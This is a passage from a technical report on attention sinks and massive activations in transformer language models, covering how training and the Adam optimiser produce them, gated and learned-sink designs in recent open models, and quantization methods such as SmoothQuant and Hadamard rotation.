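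Chen's team measured gradients at the normalised input to the attention blocks. The gradients at the first token were typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens, both in models the team trained and in released Qwen, Llama and GLM models. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect.

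These ratios may overstate the effect in any single text, because the team combined gradients over hundreds of sequences before measuring their size. Gradients at ordinary tokens, whose content varies, would cancel more than those at the first token, whose hidden state is nearly always the same.

The other half of the account concerns RMSNorm. If a hidden state is 100 times longer, a small change of fixed size turns its direction only about a hundredth as much, so it has about a hundredth of the effect on the normalised vector. For a hidden state x with normalised version y,

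size of gradient at x ≤ (g / rms(x)) · size of gradient at y

where rms(x) is the root-mean-square of x and g is the largest learned weight in RMSNorm. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, one value of 2,000 among values of 0.2 raises the root-mean-square from 0.2 to about 31 and lowers this limit about 156-fold.

On this account, the sink creates a large gradient, and the massive activation shrinks it before it reaches earlier layers. The team's measurements fit this. Attention blocks amplified gradients most at the tokens with the largest activations, but RMSNorm also shrank them most at those tokens, so the gradient passing down through the hidden state hardly changed in size.

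The two formulas show that a massive activation would relieve the pressure, but not why training would produce one. Training lowers the loss, and a large gradient does not in itself add to the loss. McClendon and colleagues also point out that the inequality sets a minimum size for the activation but no maximum. A run by Sun and colleagues is also hard to explain this way, because the model had few sinks on short texts but a largest activation of 38,470. This difficulty would not arise if that model had strong sinks further into the text.

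McClendon's team tried to check the RMSNorm formula by removing large dimensions one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root-mean-square stayed roughly constant, as the formula suggests. But removing the largest dimension changed the root-mean-square by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed roughly constant even if the gradient had not changed.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues fits the account better. They gave each head a trained key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sink moved to that key, and the massive activations disappeared. When they instead trained a sink token that passed through all the layers like any other token, it developed massive activations. The account predicts this difference, because a trained key has no hidden state in which gradients could build up. But forward explanations predict the same result, because a trained key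 is constant without needing a constant hidden state.

### Changing only the backward pass

To separate the two explanations, Chen's team designed a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and C is a positive number learned for each head. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged. A vector whose squared length is a ninth of C shrinks to a tenth of its length, and most of the gradient that flows back through it shrinks by the same factor. Since sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, V-scale mainly affects them.

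V-scale also changes the forward pass, so the team trained a control model, with about 300 million parameters, that shrinks only the gradients and leaves the value vectors unchanged. Its massive activations were much smaller than the standard model's, but substantial sinks remained. Full V-scale had a similar effect at that size and at one billion parameters. In the smaller model, it reduced the median gradient ratio at the first token from about 40 to 5.6.

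The control is the best evidence so far that the backward pass causes much of the size of massive activations. A model with the same architecture and the same forward pass formed attention sinks without massive activations. The control doesn't prove every step of the account, because shrinking the gradients also changes what the value matrices learn, and the team ran it at only one model size.

The team tested full V-scale on retrieval tasks, in which a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. The table gives accuracy in percent for the billion-parameter models. Both models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and the team adjusted the position encoding before testing them on longer texts. SmoothQuant here uses 8 bits for weights and activations, while AWQ uses 4 bits for weights only.

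| Task | Precision | Text length | Standard | V-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| several competing facts | 16-bit | 2,048 | 65.0 | 71.6 |
| several competing facts | 16-bit | 8,192 | 48.3 | 62.0 |
| several competing facts | SmoothQuant | 8,192 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| several competing facts | AWQ | 8,192 | 47.0 | 58.5 |
| one fact, harder version | 16-bit | 2,048 | 85.5 | 95.6 |
| one fact, harder version | AWQ | 2,048 | 96.2 | 85.2 |
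| one fact, harder version | AWQ | 4,096 | 78.2 | 49.8 |

V-scale did better than the standard model in all 30 combinations of precision and length on the task with competing facts. On the harder task with a single fact, it sometimes did much worse, and the team doesn't know why. Perplexity on WikiText was practically equal, at 22.84 for the standard model and 22.83 with V-scale. The averages come from five sets of test questions but only one trained model of each kind, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

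The V-scale model's advantage was clearest under a crude form of 8-bit quantization that fixes one range of activation values for all tokens in advance. The standard model's retrieval accuracy fell almost to zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its ability. Quantizing only the last matrix of each feed-forward block produced nearly the same difference. When the range could adapt to each token, both models stayed close to their 16-bit performance.

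### Weight decay and the peak

McClendon's team trained its 51-million-parameter model with different values of λ, the coefficient that sets the strength of weight decay. With stronger decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and at a lower value. Without decay, it was still growing when the run ended. The peak size was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling λ roughly halves the peak.

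A simple balance gives this result. Suppose training pushes the activation's size m upwards at a rate proportional to 1/m, while decay pulls it down at a rate proportional to λm. Growth stops when the two are equal:

c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

where c is a constant. The team chose the 1/m form because it matches the measured exponent, so the exponent can't count as a successful prediction. The same form also implies that m should grow like the square root of time before decay matters, and the weights behind the massive activation did grow that way.

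The team then resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak to test whether weight decay also causes the later decline. The median activation kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule. But the massive activation itself levelled off at a constant learning rate and did not decline.

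Shrinking weights don't explain the activation's decline under the usual schedule either. The combined size of the weights that produce it rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell. The team could not identify why these weights produced less activation than before.

Within the range where models train well, stronger weight decay seems to give more sinks but smaller activations. In Gu's models, the sink ratio rose from 15.2% without decay to 18.2% at the standard 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. It fell to 6.1% at 2.0, but the model trained badly at that setting. Without decay, Sun's 7-billion-parameter model also had fewer sinks, and its maximum activation was much larger. If bigger activations made stronger sinks, one would expect the opposite.

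### Which dimensions become massive

Random choices at the start of training help determine which dimensions carry the massive activations. Two of McClendon's runs differed only in their random seed, but the largest activation was in dimension 207 in one and dimension 263 in the other. Three Pythia-410m models with different seeds had no dimension in common among their top three. The number of affected dimensions, the layer where the massive activations first appear and the position of the sink token also varied.

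In one Pythia-410m run, the three dimensions that were largest at the end of training were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, while mid-sized dimensions shrank one after another. Tests did not support any of several explanations for why some dimensions stayed large and others shrank.

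The three surviving dimensions are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced attention to the sink by no more than 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08. Removing only the largest dimension can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much the sink depends on massive activations.

In the 51-million-parameter model, the team also enlarged the sink token's hidden state and resumed training for a few hundred steps. Training removed 73% of the excess length when the team had enlarged only the largest dimension, and 71% when they had spread the increase over 16 dimensions. Training appears to regulate the token's overall length rather than one special coordinate. But this model was trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and its largest dimension isn't much larger than the next few, unlike in a fully trained Pythia model, where the same test might give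 a different result.

### Why Adam favours single dimensions

In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients pushing up the largest dimensions were far weaker than the weight decay pulling them down. These dimensions survive because of how the optimiser rescales gradients. Nearly all the language models discussed so far use Adam or its variant AdamW, which changes each weight by

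−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore takes steps nearly as large as one with big gradients.

Adam's update rule also gives individual dimensions a special role, which the architecture mostly does not. In a model with RMSNorm, rotating all the hidden states and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the predictions unchanged, apart from the effect of the learned normalisation weights. Plain gradient descent would train the rotated model in the same way as the original, but Adam would not, because it scales the update to each weight separately and a rotation mixes the weights together.

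According to McClendon's summary, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concluded in 2023 that Adam causes hidden states to line up with single dimensions, and ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes. If they are right, running Adam in rotated coordinates should reduce the outliers. In 2024, Kaul and colleagues proposed OrthoAdam, which uses this idea.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested it with an optimiser called SOAP, which applies AdamW in rotated coordinates that it works out from the gradients during training. They measured outliers by taking each dimension's root-mean-square over all tokens, s_j, and computing

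kurtosis = average of s_j⁴ / (average of s_j²)²

This value is 1 if all dimensions are equally large, and equals the number of dimensions if only one is nonzero. The table shows results for a 125-million-parameter model before and after quantizing its weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Training setting | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
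| AdamW, no dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| the same, with larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP, no dropout, higher learning rate | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |

The third and last rows differ only in the optimiser. Training with SOAP cut the kurtosis by more than 90% and produced a model that predicted text better and was far easier to quantize. Raising ε, which makes Adam's steps depend more on the size of the gradient, lowered the kurtosis but not the damage from quantization. The 8-bit figures for AdamW vary widely between repeated quantizations of the same model, so their ranking is unreliable.

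The outliers depend on the architecture as well as on Adam. He et al. designed a block without the usual normalisation layers and used AdamW to train a 7-billion-parameter model built from it. The model's kurtosis stayed below 10, while that of a standard model with about the same loss exceeded 600. The gradient account would predict this, since without RMSNorm a large activation no longer shrinks gradients. The learned weights in the normalisation layers are not the cause, because a version without them had the highest kurtosis of the kinds of normalisation compared.

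An identity in the same paper shows what a rotation can and can't change. Take the table of hidden states for n tokens and d dimensions, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · kurtosis + squared dot products between different columns = squared dot products between all rows

where each side adds up the squares over all pairs, and on the right each row is also paired with itself. The right side is large if many tokens point in similar directions or if one token is enormous. Rotating the hidden states leaves it unchanged. On the left, a rotation can only move the total between outlier dimensions and correlations among ordinary ones.

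A vector of length 2,622 can consist of one massive activation or of 4,096 coordinates of about 41 each. Both have the same root-mean-square, so RMSNorm shrinks the gradients equally, and either can give the token a constant key. Adam can therefore explain why the length is concentrated in a few dimensions without explaining why the vector became so long.

### Larger models without the usual outliers

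Dettmers and colleagues had linked the spread of outliers to model size. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) argued that training choices matter more. They used AdamW to train 6-billion-parameter models with different settings, then measured how much average accuracy on eight tests fell after quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits.

Quantization lowered accuracy by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with 0.001. Dropout made the drop in accuracy larger, while limiting the size of gradients made it smaller. Models trained with the 16-bit format fp16 lost more accuracy than those trained with bf16, which covers a much wider range of values. At one layer, the rounding error in the activations was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model.

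The team then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. Different passages of the paper report that quantization lowered the model's accuracy by 0.24%, lowered it by 0.26%, or raised it by 0.08%. Quantization had lowered the accuracy of Meta's OPT-66B by about 42% on a similar set of tests.

These results show that a large model trained with AdamW can avoid severe outliers, but they don't fully explain how. None of the 6-billion-parameter versions, even those that lost the most accuracy, had a dimension that met the threshold of 6.0 from *LLM.int8()*. The usual outliers must therefore be missing because of something that all the versions shared, such as the architecture, the data or the training software, rather than the settings that the team varied.

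According to McClendon and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimiser that doesn't favour single dimensions and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual activation outliers. This is far more text than the other optimiser experiments used, so the absence of outliers was not just a result of too little training.

Sinks don't depend on Adam in the same way, since they survived the change of optimiser in Guo's small models. Gated attention removes most sinks without changing the optimiser. Whether a head needs a place for its spare attention depends on how it computes its weights and output, and any optimiser that trains the model well enough will have to accommodate that need where it exists.

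## What developers of large models have built in

Developers must choose a model's architecture before training it for months on trillions of tokens, so they tend to include only components they trust. Since August 2025, several large open models have included learned sinks, gated attention or gated normalisation. These models trained successfully, so the components work at full scale. How much each one helps is less clear, because a new model usually changes many parts at once and few developers publish a comparison in which only one part differs. All of this evidence comes from open models, since companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how attention works in their closed ones.

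### The learned sink in GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS is a pair of open models with 117 and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every attention head. For logits z_1 to z_T, the weights are

weight_j = e^(z_j) / (e^b + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_T))

where b is one number that each head learns during training. The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than one. The missing share, e^b divided by the denominator, belongs to no token and has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output.

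Suppose b is 8 and a token can attend to 100 tokens, all with a logit of 0. Together they receive about 3% of the attention, so the head outputs almost nothing. If one of them matches the query and its logit rises to 12, it receives 98%. An ordinary head could behave this way only if a real token had a high logit and a very short value vector.

Half of the layers in GPT-OSS let each token attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and the other half allow full attention. In the windowed layers, later tokens can't use the first token as a sink because it is outside their window, but the learned bias is always available as one. OpenAI gives a more general reason for the bias, which is that it lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens".

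A fixed b is less effective in the full layers. With b at 8, a window of 128 tokens with logits of 0 receives 4% of the attention, and the learned sink receives the rest. At the full length of 131,072 tokens, the tokens would receive 98%. To bring that back to 4%, the head would have to lower all their logits by about 6.9. Yang and Song measured a first-token sink in the full layers of GPT-OSS.

The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the learned sinks add only 2,304 numbers to its 117 billion parameters. However, according to Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documentation, PyTorch's standard attention routine doesn't support these models because applying a learned sink requires access to the logits before the softmax, so users have to choose a different routine.

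Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS has no massive activations. The learned sink may not be the only reason, because OpenAI also clamps values inside the feed-forward blocks, which create massive activations in Llama models.

### Earlier versions of the learned sink

Miller's 2023 proposal is the same formula with b fixed at zero. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes an early test of such ideas by the team that coined the term "attention sink". The team trained models with 160 million parameters and then generated long texts with a limited cache. The standard model had to retain four initial tokens to stay stable. A model with Miller's softmax still needed several, while a model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed only one. Evidently, the model with Miller's softmax still formed sinks on real tokens despite the extra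 1 in the denominator.

A dedicated sink token passes through every layer and has its own hidden state. In 2024, Sun and colleagues replaced this token with a trained key and value in each head, and Gu and colleagues showed that the value could be zero. GPT-OSS also drops the key and keeps only the logit b.

MIT HAN Lab argues that this makes the sink less flexible, since a key can match some queries better than others while b is the same for all of them. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the share of attention that the learned sink absorbs also depends on the logits of the real tokens, which change with every query. The lab also writes that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to the lab's work. In the model card, OpenAI only describes the bias as "similar to" Miller's softmax and to attention sinks, and cites both.

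The lab further suggests that learned sinks help GPT-OSS tolerate 4-bit weights, which is possible but untested. Massive activations mainly make activations harder to quantize, while the 4-bit format in GPT-OSS applies to the weights of its experts. OpenAI also kept those weights quantized during the later stages of training, so the models could adapt to the lower precision.

### Gated attention in Qwen3-Next and later models

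Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, instead gates the output of each attention head. Alibaba's Qwen team presented the model as its next-generation architecture, according to the blog post *Gated Attention* (2025). Only some of its layers need the gate. The model places one layer of gated softmax attention between runs of three linear attention layers, according to *gated attention*, a guide to such designs.

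A linear layer can do nothing without a sink. It keeps a table of fixed size, called the state, instead of the keys and values of all past tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* uses this simplified form:

state_t = decay_t · state_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ
output_t = gate_t ⊙ (state_tᵀ q_t)

Each token adds the product of its key k_t and value v_t to the state, where older entries fade. Multiplying the state by the query q_t gives the output, so each earlier token's value is weighted by how closely its key matches the current query. These weights don't have to sum to one, so if the query matches none of the stored keys, the output is close to zero even before the gate is applied.

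Other developers have used the gate without linear attention layers. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI, has 60 softmax attention layers, each with a gate. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that this model and two smaller ones completed training without any sudden jumps in the loss. All three also normalise the output of each block.

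*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides a rare matched comparison of versions with and without the gate, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The gate raised the average test score from 49.86 to 50.33, with the largest gains in general knowledge and code. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters and uses multi-head latent attention, a design introduced by DeepSeek that saves memory by caching a short compressed vector for each token instead of its full keys and values. The gate depends only on the current token, so it adds nothing to the cache.

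A gain of 0.47 points is small enough that another pair of runs might give a different result. Still, it suggests that gating does no harm, and may help slightly, when a model also compresses its cache. The comparison covers only test scores, so it doesn't show whether the gate removed the sinks.

### Kimi K3

The largest open model with gated attention is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers: 69 with a form of linear attention and 24 with gated latent attention. The gated layers still use a softmax over the whole text, and the SGLang project, which makes software for running language models, describes them as the part that gives K3 full access to its context.

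In announcing K3, Kimi (2026) credits the gate with better "attention selectivity" and doesn't mention sinks. The technical report gives benchmark scores for texts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks or massive activations, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out. In that paper's own tests, gating barely reduced the sinks, but the models had about a million parameters, which is too small to settle how K3 behaves.

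Two other parts of K3 could affect massive activations. The first is a new activation function in the feed-forward blocks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that the function responds normally to small values but caps large ones, because intermediate values might otherwise grow too large. The cap would limit the squaring that creates massive activations in Llama models, although large weights after the cap could still produce extreme values.

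K3 also replaces the single running sum in which massive activations persist. It groups its layers into blocks of up to 12, and each layer takes a weighted combination of earlier blocks' outputs. Later layers could therefore give little weight to an output that contains an extreme value. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that this change improves prediction slightly but consistently, and adds about 4% to training costs and 2% to the costs of running the model.

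Kimi's developers claim that the whole design has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure includes the effects of the linear layers, the new connections between layers, the larger pool of experts and better training data, so it is little evidence of the gate's own effect.

### Marin's choice of both gates

Marin 535B-A23B combines gated attention with GatedNorm, the input-dependent gate that Qiu and colleagues placed after RMSNorm. Open Athena, which develops its models in public, finished pretraining it on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Three quarters of its layers attend only to the most recent 2,048 tokens.

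*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists gated attention as a standard component and GatedNorm as a notable one. The team had 768 Nvidia GB200 processors from mid-July and a December deadline, so it judged each feature by the training speed it achieved in practice, and a failed run would have been very costly. Two earlier Marin models had trained without sudden jumps in the loss. A very different design would have lost the benefit of that experience, so it needed a larger expected gain. The team also wanted an architecture similar to published ones, so that later work could build on existing results. Marin's use of gated attention therefore partly reflects its earlier use by others.

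GatedNorm requires little extra arithmetic. *[moe] Add gated norm support and ablation launch script* (2026), a proposed change to Marin's code, adds a gate with a 16-unit middle layer after each RMSNorm in the attention and feed-forward parts. In a model with Marin's width of 6,144 and 48 layers, the gates would add about 19 million parameters, or less than 0.1% of those active for each token. The slowdown may be proportionally larger, because processors also spend time moving data between small operations.

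The proposal included a script to compare models with and without GatedNorm, using about 10^19 arithmetic operations. The final Marin run took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. A gain in the test would have helped the final run only if it persisted at 250,000 times the computation.

The Marin team also publishes a forecast of the loss before each large run. Dial reports that its two earlier mixture-of-experts models finished within 1% of their forecasts. In September, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the 535-billion-parameter run was also matching its predictions. This is good evidence that the architecture scales predictably, but a 1% margin is too coarse to show what gating contributes. If the loss is about 2, then 1% is 0.02, almost three times the 0.007 by which gated attention lowered the loss in Qiu and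 colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model.

A.X K2, from the South Korean company SK Telecom, uses the same two gates. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers added gated attention to reduce sinks and improve the loss, and GatedNorm to suppress outliers and make training more stable. They also expected GatedNorm to make the model easier to run with 4-bit numbers. The previous version, A.X K1, relied on extra normalisation around each block, but the developers considered this redundant in A.X K2 and removed it.

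| Model | Date | Mechanism | What its developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | August 2025 | learned sink in every head | a head can attend to no token |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | gated attention among linear layers | a next-generation architecture |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | gated attention, normalised block outputs | no sudden jumps in the loss |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | gated latent attention among linear layers | better attention selectivity |
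| A.X K2 | August 2026 | gated latent attention, GatedNorm | fewer sinks and outliers, better loss |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | gated latent attention | average score up from 49.86 to 50.33 |
| Marin 535B | November 2026 | gated attention, GatedNorm | loss in line with the forecast |

### Why smooth training is weak evidence for gating

Several of these developers emphasise stable training, which gating could plausibly improve. In experiments by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, gating allowed higher learning rates. But stability also depends on choices unrelated to attention. In one of Marin's small test models, the largest jump in the gradient of the token embeddings was about 6 times the median. Raising the embeddings' learning rate by 20% increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% to about 700 times. Dial reports that the team solved the problem by changing how the optimiser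 treated the embeddings.

The optimiser may also affect the outliers directly. Trinity Large, Kimi K3 and Marin all use versions of Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole, without the per-weight scaling that probably makes Adam concentrate large values in single dimensions. A low maximum activation in one of these models could therefore come from Muon, a gate or both.

### Large models with ordinary softmax attention

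Developers have also trained very large models without learned sinks or gates. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B use ordinary softmax attention, and both have strong sinks and massive activations. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, uses softmax attention in every layer. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes its training on 15.5 trillion tokens with Muon and QK-Clip, a safeguard that limits the size of attention logits. Sinks and massive activations don't prevent a model from training well at this scale.

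The developers of all three models nevertheless changed the attention mechanism in a later model. Alibaba added gates in Qwen3-Next, Moonshot added them in Kimi K3, and DeepSeek added learned sinks in DeepSeek-V4. These companies already had designs that worked, so their choices are more informative than those of a developer building its first large model. But they also read one another's papers, so their decisions are not independent tests.

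Google's Gemma models and Zhipu AI's early GLM-4 models instead add normalisation around each block. This worked well in the 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sun and colleagues, but Gemma-3 models still have some of the largest activations of any released model. Normalisation limits what a block can add, but the learned weights can scale its output back up, and dozens of layers can still add to the same dimension.

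## Quantization experiments

Large models can train well despite outliers, but outliers make them harder to quantize to 8 or 4 bits. Several methods can reduce this problem after training. Since 2025, hardware that computes directly with 4-bit numbers has changed which of these methods are worth using.

### How one large value erases the rest

In the usual form of quantization, as Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, describe it, a group of values shares one step size:

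step = largest magnitude / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where N is the number of bits. Each value is divided by the step and rounded to a whole number. With 8 bits, these whole numbers run from −127 to 127.

Suppose a vector contains one value of 1,000 and all the others are near 1. With 8 bits, the step is 1,000 / 127, or about 7.9, so every value below 3.9 rounds to zero, which leaves only the outlier. If the largest value were 1, the step would be 0.008 and rounding would barely change the values. With 4 bits, each side of zero has only seven levels, and the outlier makes the step about 143.

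Deleting the outliers doesn't solve the problem, because the model depends on them. When Dettmers and colleagues set the six outlier dimensions of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they did the same to six random dimensions.

Quantization methods usually keep the running sum at 16 bits and quantize the inputs to the weight matrices, most of which are normalised copies of that sum. Normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the ordinary values along with the outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, Li's team measured 1.26 for the outlier and 0.0048 for the average value. The 8-bit step would then be 0.0099, so an average value would still round to zero.

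### Which values share a scale

The damage an outlier causes in quantization depends on which values share a step size, or scale, and on whether the outlier recurs at nearly every token or only at a few.

| One scale for | An outlier dimension spoils | A massive activation spoils |
|---|---|---|
| the whole table of tokens (per tensor) | all tokens | all tokens |
| each token | all tokens | its own token |
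| each block of 16 or 32 values within a token | its block, at every token | its block, at one token |

Quantizing the activations of Meta's OPT-66B to 8 bits with one scale per tensor cut average accuracy from 69.5% to 33.1%. With one scale per token, accuracy was 32.9%. When Xiao and colleagues simulated a separate scale for each dimension, it was 69.4%. We would expect these results if outlier dimensions cause most of the accuracy loss in OPT.

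Ordinary 8-bit hardware can't use a separate scale for each dimension. A matrix multiplication adds up products x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + …, one for each dimension. If all the x values of a token share a scale, the processor can multiply the sum by it once. Separate scales would have to be applied to each product before adding, which the fast 8-bit routines don't allow.

### Keeping outlier dimensions in 16 bits

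*LLM.int8()*, the 2022 method from Dettmers and colleagues, splits the sum in two. Let O be the set of dimensions in which at least one token has a value above 6.0. Then

output = Σ x_j w_j over j in O, in 16 bits + scale · Σ x̄_j w̄_j over all other j, in 8 bits

where the bars mark quantized values. The rule covers both kinds of outlier, since one large value is enough to put a dimension in O. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such dimensions, so more than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits.

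A 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 when quantized to 8 bits with one scale per tensor, and 12.45 with *LLM.int8()*. With one scale per tensor, it did worse than a model half its size quantized the same way, which had a perplexity of 14.59.

A scheme that fits its levels to the range between the lowest and highest values reached 13.94 without any split. Most outlier dimensions are one-sided, so a range centred on zero can waste nearly half its levels. This advantage disappeared once the outliers were handled separately.

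The split saves memory, but it can slow the model down. Xiao and colleagues found that OPT-13B processed a batch of four 256-token texts in 153 milliseconds at 16-bit precision and 237 milliseconds with *LLM.int8()*. But Dettmers and colleagues found a speedup of about two for the much larger matrix multiplications in a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Moving the scale into the weights

SmoothQuant keeps all the multiplications in 8 bits. It divides each dimension of the activations by a factor s_j and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves every product unchanged:

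x_j w_j = (x_j / s_j) · (s_j w_j), with s_j = max|x_j|^α / max|w_j|^(1−α)

The maxima come from a set of sample texts, and α sets how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. Suppose an outlier dimension reaches 64, while all other activations and all weights reach 1. With α at 0.5, the factor is 8, so the dimension reaches 8 in both the activations and the weights. An 8-bit step of 0.06 is easily small enough for both.

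On OPT-175B, plain 8-bit quantization reduced average accuracy from 66.9% to 35.5%. The fastest version of SmoothQuant, which uses one scale per tensor, fixed in advance, scored 66.8%. In the OPT-13B test above, this version took 112 milliseconds, less than the 16-bit model.

With 4 bits, the step in the same example would be about 1.1, and ordinary values below 0.57 would round to zero. The method also suits outlier dimensions better than massive activations. If one token sets the maximum for a dimension, the weights for that dimension have to grow because of that token alone.

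The idea is still in use for 4-bit attention, and Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *HiFA4* on the queries and keys of five models. It helped Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B but made no difference to the other three or harmed them. The researchers traced the largest key outlier in Qwen3-8B to a single learned normalisation weight in the first layer, which is about 34, compared with an average of 2.87 across layers. That weight turned an ordinary value of about 1.08 into one of about 155. Because the cause is a fixed parameter, the outlier appears in every text and a fixed factor can correct it.

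Fixed factors work less well if the sample texts are unlike the text the model later writes. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeQuant2* that the activations of Qwen3-4B-Thinking varied about 20% more over the first 30 tokens of a reasoning trace than when the model answered without reasoning. The outlier dimensions were also stronger at the first token than at the 400th. The team therefore added early reasoning tokens to the samples and combined scaling with rotation.

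### Rotating the vector

A rotation spreads an outlier over all the dimensions. Most methods use a Hadamard matrix H, in which every entry is +1/√d or −1/√d for a vector of d numbers. It grows from a two-by-two pattern:

H_2 = (1/√2) · [1, 1; 1, −1]

The matrix for four dimensions comes from replacing each entry of this pattern with a copy of the whole pattern multiplied by that entry. Repeating the step doubles the number of dimensions each time. If x has 1,000 in one of its 4,096 coordinates and zeros elsewhere, every coordinate of Hx is plus or minus 1,000/64, or about 15.6 in magnitude.

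The rotation doesn't change the model's output, because (Hx) · (Hw) = x · w. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used this to rotate the entire hidden state of Llama models, after merging the learned normalisation weights into the next matrix so that RMSNorm would not interfere. Most of the rotations can also be merged into the weights, leaving about one and a half Hadamard transforms per layer to compute at run time.

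*QuaRot* raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B from 5.47 to 6.10 when it quantized the weights, activations and attention cache to 4 bits. It quotes a perplexity of 83.12 for SmoothQuant, but part of the difference comes from how the weights were rounded. The 6.10 result used GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. With plain rounding, *QuaRot*'s perplexity was 8.37, about a tenth of the SmoothQuant figure.

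*SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotation from data instead of using a fixed one. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, average accuracy was 71.0% with *SpinQuant* and 35.5% with GPTQ alone. When all the rotations were merged into the weights, with no Hadamard transforms at run time, accuracy was 61.0%.

Rotation helps least at the tokens with massive activations. Suppose the other 4,095 values in the example are about 1 in size. Together they shift each rotated coordinate by about 1, so the largest coordinate is around 19. Quantizing to 8 bits, with a step of 0.15, preserves those shifts, but quantizing to 4 bits, with a step of 2.7, loses most of them.

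*DFRot* (2024) compared Hadamard matrices with random rotations. Both worked well for 8-bit activations, but Hadamard matrices were much better at 4 bits. Keeping the tokens with massive activations in 16 bits closed the gap in all the Llama models tested. The gap may arise because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single value of 1,000 evenly across all coordinates, while a random rotation spreads it unevenly, with a largest coordinate of nearly 60.

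### Storing a fixed prefix

Because the first token's hidden state doesn't depend on the text that follows, a full-precision model can process that token once, and the quantized model can reuse the result:

keys = [K_prefix, K_text], values = [V_prefix, V_text]

Only the text part passes through the quantized layers. For models without instruction tuning, *IntactKV* (2024) stores the keys and values of only the BOS token. In the paper's tests, correcting the stored keys and values of BOS and certain delimiters reduced the quantization error more than correcting those of other tokens. The precision of a sink token's keys and values thus matters even though the token's content hardly does, probably because so many later tokens attend to it.

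A prefix of one token isn't enough if massive activations also occur later in the text. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) uses a prefix called CushionCache so that attention sinks form in the prefix instead of the text. In LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, attention moved to the prefix, and no sink formed at later tokens. The activation outliers shrank to between 1% and 2% of their original size.

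Prefixes help most when all tokens share a quantization scale, because the massive activations no longer determine that scale. An outlier dimension that is large at every token would remain, so prefixes and rotations address partly different problems.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

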